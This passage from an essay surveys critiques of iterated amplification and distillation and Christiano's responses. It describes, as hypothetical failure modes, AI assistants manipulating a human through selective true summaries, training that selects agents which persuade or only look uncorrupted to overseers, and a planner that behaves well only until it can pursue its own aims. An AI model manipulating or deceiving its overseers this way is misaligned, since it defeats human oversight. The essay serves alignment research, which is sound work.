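In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, also a prize entry, Armstrong (2018) worked from the conditions in Cotra's summary. He had no real objection to distillation and thought whether it worked was mostly an empirical question. His first criticism was that "preserving alignment" isn't a meaningful idea, because agents are aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages.

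Armstrong granted that some process could probably make each new agent as safe as its predecessor on the old tasks with the old policies. But each round is meant to produce an agent that attempts more tasks and has more policies to choose from. The scheme needs the new agent to be aligned on the larger set of tasks when using the larger set of policies, and safety on the old tasks doesn't imply this.

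Dividing work into small, safe tasks doesn't avoid the difficulty, because whether a task is harmless depends on its context. For example, an AI driving someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon, and the right choice depends on whether it is a common pigeon or the last male of a nearly extinct species. If every assistant has to know the full context, the tasks are no longer small. If they don't, someone has to specify every possible trade-off in advance, which Armstrong thought was as hard as building a fully friendly AI.

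He then imagined a late round in which the human works on something of immense importance, such as ending death. The human can't follow the details and depends on assistants to summarise information and predict results. Like ministers who control everything a king hears, the assistants can lead the human to almost any decision through their choice of words, even if every statement is true. A shared bias is enough for this to happen, even if they don't conspire. Human preferences are also vague and contradictory, so perhaps every summary changes them somewhat.

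Armstrong listed the problems that would need solutions:

- preventing very capable agents from coordinating with each other;
- preventing deliberate manipulation of the human;
- defining what it means to inform someone;
- turning a person's unsettled preferences into a single goal;
- keeping that goal stable when the AI's picture of the world changes;
- defining what it means for an action to have a small impact.

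He didn't see how the scheme would solve these as a side effect when nobody had designed it to.

Ordinary behaviour could also create manipulative agents. Suppose the human asks many assistants for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. Distillation then favours whatever produces acceptable plans fastest, and after a few rounds the assistants may have become experts in persuading the human. If the human checks for corrupted assistants, distillation favours those that look uncorrupted. A well-meaning human in an early round might also distrust the people who will hold the position later, and think it moral to have the assistants work out how to steer them. The next agent would then learn manipulation from that human.

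Armstrong's last criticism, which he held least confidently, was that little of the method might be left once someone had solved these problems. A developer who could identify human values correctly could program them into an AI directly. He allowed one way the scheme might succeed, which was for people to use a moderately amplified system, say the tenth, to help solve the problem of human values, and then build a safe AI by other means. He said advocates didn't usually present the approach this way. Christiano, however, partly saw it this way. He wrote in the prize discussion that a significant part of the value he expected came from cases in which the approach stops working at some level of ability, though proof of such a limit would make him much more pessimistic.

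Commenters objected that Cotra's summary, Armstrong's main source, didn't mention corrigibility, which may be easier to learn than a complete set of values. Christiano saw many possible concerns about his use of corrigibility, but didn't see why contradictory human values should be one of them. Someone who had worked with Ought thought it fair to say that building a system out of human work doesn't guarantee alignment, but saw an advantage in having many tasks that people can understand, because people could look through them to find out how a problem arose if the system became powerful.

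### No setting that works throughout

In March 2018, Yudkowsky combined his objections into a general one. He said that when he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer dealt with it but seemed to make another worse. He couldn't see any "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" for which the whole scheme worked. He added that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding of it.

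Several of the choices he discussed help with one problem at the expense of another:

| Choice | What it helps with | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Copy people exactly | The copies are as trustworthy as the people | Only a superintelligence could make such copies |
| Copy people roughly | A weaker and less dangerous AI can make the copies | The copies may do harm that nobody can detect |
| Have each person work for one day | Developers can collect enough examples | The copies may never understand a difficult subject |
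| Forbid the AI to ask people questions | An untrusted superintelligence stays contained | It has to learn from whatever examples it is given |
| Have a million predictors check each other | An honest predictor can expose the others | The system runs about a million times slower |

Yudkowsky expected any real attempt to end in one of three ways. If developers waited until they had enough computing power and human examples, the project would never begin. If they used weak AIs to imitate people, the project would fail. If they used a superintelligence, it would kill them. He concluded that the scheme can't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence", and he didn't think a few more insights would change this. He also asked why, if developers could trust a very powerful AI to imitate people faithfully, they couldn't use whatever method made that possible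 to align a powerful AI in the first place. This is close to the argument for direct distillation.

Christiano's replies describe one consistent setting, in which imperfect imitators do no harmful optimisation and a stronger overseer checks them using informed oversight and the worst-case techniques. This avoids the choice between exact and rough copies, but it makes safety depend on those two unsolved problems. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced he was doomed.

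In his closing reply, Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had described legitimate difficulties. He largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, but not with Yudkowsky's account of his views. He had the impression that Yudkowsky thought the remaining problems were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but he had no clear sense of why.

### Whether other approaches face the same problems

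Christiano suspected that part of the disagreement was about the alternatives. He argued that any other approach would have to deal with the same three difficulties: understanding which forms of optimisation cause trouble, preventing hidden optimisers in systems about as capable as their overseers, and making sure that an AI pursues its task and nothing else.

MIRI's main research at the time was on the foundations of agency, such as how an agent should make decisions or reason about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. Christiano thought this would help a little but didn't expect it to make the three difficulties much easier. Working on it seemed to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties" when researchers had hardly tried to work on them directly. He preferred to work on philosophical problems as they came up in a particular plan.

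He thought the foundational work could avoid these problems only by building powerful AI without large-scale machine learning. He considered this such a serious handicap that he would try it only after becoming quite pessimistic about everything else. If he had to choose between beating Google to powerful AI this way and proving that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, he didn't think the choice was obvious. His own problems didn't seem that hard to him, and he felt he was making continuous progress.

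Yudkowsky didn't claim to have a better plan. He said he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that showed how to align a powerful AI, and he thought it strange to expect anyone to have a nearly workable scheme yet. He thought a sensible researcher would have ideas that dealt with some problems and created others, and would clearly identify the big problems that remained unsolved. He regarded any idea that squarely attacked even one of the difficulties as a large and unusual achievement, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. The two agreed that the problems were unsolved but disagreed about whether solving them would be easier than solving alignment some other way.

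In 2022 MIRI's criticism became broader. Nate Soares, then its executive director, argued that most alignment plans avoid what he saw as the hardest problem, that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour will. Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect failure, including that an AI trained on safe tasks may not stay safe on dangerous ones, and that people can't check the plans that would matter most.

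### When dividing a problem is progress

If a mathematician shows that theorem A follows from lemmas B and C, the result may be a major step or an empty one. It helps if B and C together really do imply A, if both can be true at once, and if they are easier to prove than A or are needed for something else anyway. The critics of iterated amplification challenged different conditions, and they didn't all start from Christiano's admissions:

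| Critic | What the critic disputes | Basis of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| eric_langlois, 2018 | The parts are easier than the whole | How people would naturally use amplification |
| lucarade, 2018 | The parts together are enough | Christiano's own list of problems, assumed solved |
| Armstrong, 2018 | The parts are enough, and are easier than the whole | The conditions in Cotra's summary |
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | The parts can all work at once, and are easier than the whole | Conversations with Christiano |
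| Soares and Yudkowsky, 2022 | The parts would be enough for very capable AI | General views about how AI abilities develop |

The best evidence that the parts are not enough comes from Christiano's 2021 interview with Filan, AXRP's host. Cotra had said in 2018 that her three conditions were probably insufficient, but she didn't say what was missing. Christiano identified a gap. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by dividing the question into smaller questions, because someone has to go and look. A neural network learns a huge number of such facts in training. A large team of people could find them by reading all the training data, but iterated amplification requires the trained agents to be able to do every piece of a task. An agent that knows the height of the tower doesn't necessarily know how to find and read an article about it.

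Christiano therefore added a part, which he called imitative generalisation. Training no longer searches only for a network that gives good answers. It searches for a reference manual that people can use, in roughly this way:

1. The training process proposes a manual full of facts about the world.
2. People who trust the manual use it to do a task with a known result, such as predicting the next word of a web page.
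3. The process changes the manual so that their predictions improve.
4. People then use the finished manual to answer questions that they couldn't have answered without it.

The manual would contain what a network learns but wouldn't have a goal of its own. Christiano admitted that the idea is "completely screwed if that manual is in text". A network with a billion parameters might simulate the world atom by atom, and a manual of a billion numbers would be much harder to search for than the network. Readers could also use it to find where the atoms are but not where the people are. So the parts he had listed by 2018 were not enough, and the part he then added raised a problem similar to the one it was meant to solve.

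It is less clear whether the parts can all work at once. Giving each agent only a fragment of the input makes it more secure, but takes away skills such as translation and makes it harder for the group to notice a malicious program. Voting makes agents more reliable but loses some of the capability gained through amplification. These losses don't rule out a working combination, and Christiano's condition for net progress in a round describes when such a loss is acceptable. Yudkowsky said that he couldn't see a combination that worked, which is weaker than showing that none exists. But no one, including Christiano, has shown even on paper that a single version can make net progress despite all these losses.

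The scheme's case is strongest on whether the parts are easier than the original problem. Amplification lets each overseer judge a system somewhat less capable than itself, whereas people would otherwise have to judge systems much more capable than themselves. One prize entrant objected that every round brings new kinds of questions, so developers need a guarantee about questions they can't yet sample. Christiano agreed and thought this might well be the shakiest part of the scheme, but it seemed to him significantly easier than the full problem because a smarter agent could recognise the failures that mattered. The overseer's advantage depends entirely on amplification working. It is also smaller than it first appeared, because a more capable overseer can still lack information that the system it judges has. Christiano suspected in 2016 that this problem, known as informed oversight, might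 contain the whole difficulty.

His argument that researchers must solve these problems anyway covers only some of them. Any developer who trains a powerful AI by rewarding it needs to know whether the AI's good results hide something bad and whether it will behave well in unfamiliar situations, so informed oversight and worst-case performance would remain important even if iterated amplification failed. But dividing thought into one-day pieces, arranging votes among copies and hiding most of an input from each agent matter mainly because the scheme requires them, so much of that work would lose its value if people gave up the scheme.

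Moving a difficulty can also make it easier to overlook. A commenter under the prize post worried that iterated amplification, especially with high-bandwidth oversight, looks plausibly safe even to someone who has never heard of attacks on the overseer. Governments facing a war or economic competition might dismiss such problems as too obscure. An AI that is slightly less risky than its rivals could then increase the overall danger, because more people would be willing to use it.

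### Christiano's later view

By 2021 Christiano was applying a version of the charge to his own research. He told Filan that he was afraid of subproblems that assume some part of an algorithm will work. For example, a researcher might assume that a model adopts whatever goal its training rewards, and design everything else around that. Researchers who do this often end up "pushing an inordinate amount of the difficulty into that step". He preferred assumptions about the world, such as that no single decision can do much damage, because they can absorb only a limited amount of the problem. The oversight lemma, which holds that a student of an aligned and more capable overseer will be aligned, is an assumption of the kind he had come to distrust.

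He also no longer expected the final solution to have separate parts. He still found it useful to study the training signal and the model's reliability one at a time, but guessed that any method that solved one would also solve the other. Separating what a model knows from what it is trying to do seemed to him almost necessary to fully solve either. This partly supports the critics, since it suggests that several of the listed problems share a core. But that core is more specific than "alignment", and researchers can test a proposed algorithm against examples of it.

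Christiano gave about 50–50 odds of finding an algorithm that makes something like deep learning safe without making it uncompetitive. He attributed MIRI's greater pessimism mainly to a belief that intelligence can't be separated from the goal it serves. MIRI also doubted that developers would implement a complicated method correctly the first time, even if he found one. Some researchers at AI companies disagreed with him from the opposite side, because they expected people to be able to follow most of what AI systems do.

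In December 2022 Christiano discussed the same questions with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano described a planning AI whose decisions people evaluate with the help of a supervising AI. He named two main ways this could fail: the evaluations might not be good enough, or the planner might behave well only until it had a chance to pursue its own aims. These correspond to informed oversight and worst-case performance, the two problems his 2018 approach depended on solving.

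Alfour supposed that the supervisor can judge plans up to a day ahead, and that the planner then becomes able to plan for years. The planner proposes a plan that does harm in the distant future, and the supervisor approves it. Christiano asked what would improve the planner without improving the supervisor. In his design the two are trained as parts of one model and see the same data, so whatever teaches the planner to look further ahead should also help the supervisor. He still worried about the case where the planner implicitly knows something the supervisor doesn't use. His question also applies to Soares's claim that abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does, because judging plans is also an ability and might carry over too.

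Alfour then argued that even a well-aligned AI might build, or become part of, a larger system that nobody can align. Christiano answered that this only defers the problem. If every AI is dangerous only because of the next system, the real difficulty must appear somewhere, and he wanted to know where. He agreed that human feedback, adversarial training and tools for reading a model's internals would do little about the danger Alfour described, in which many systems and tools together cause harm but no single one represents the harmful plan.

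More recent work has tended to take up parts of the scheme rather than judge it as a whole. Two examples are the 2026 essay on act-based agents and ARC's current programme.
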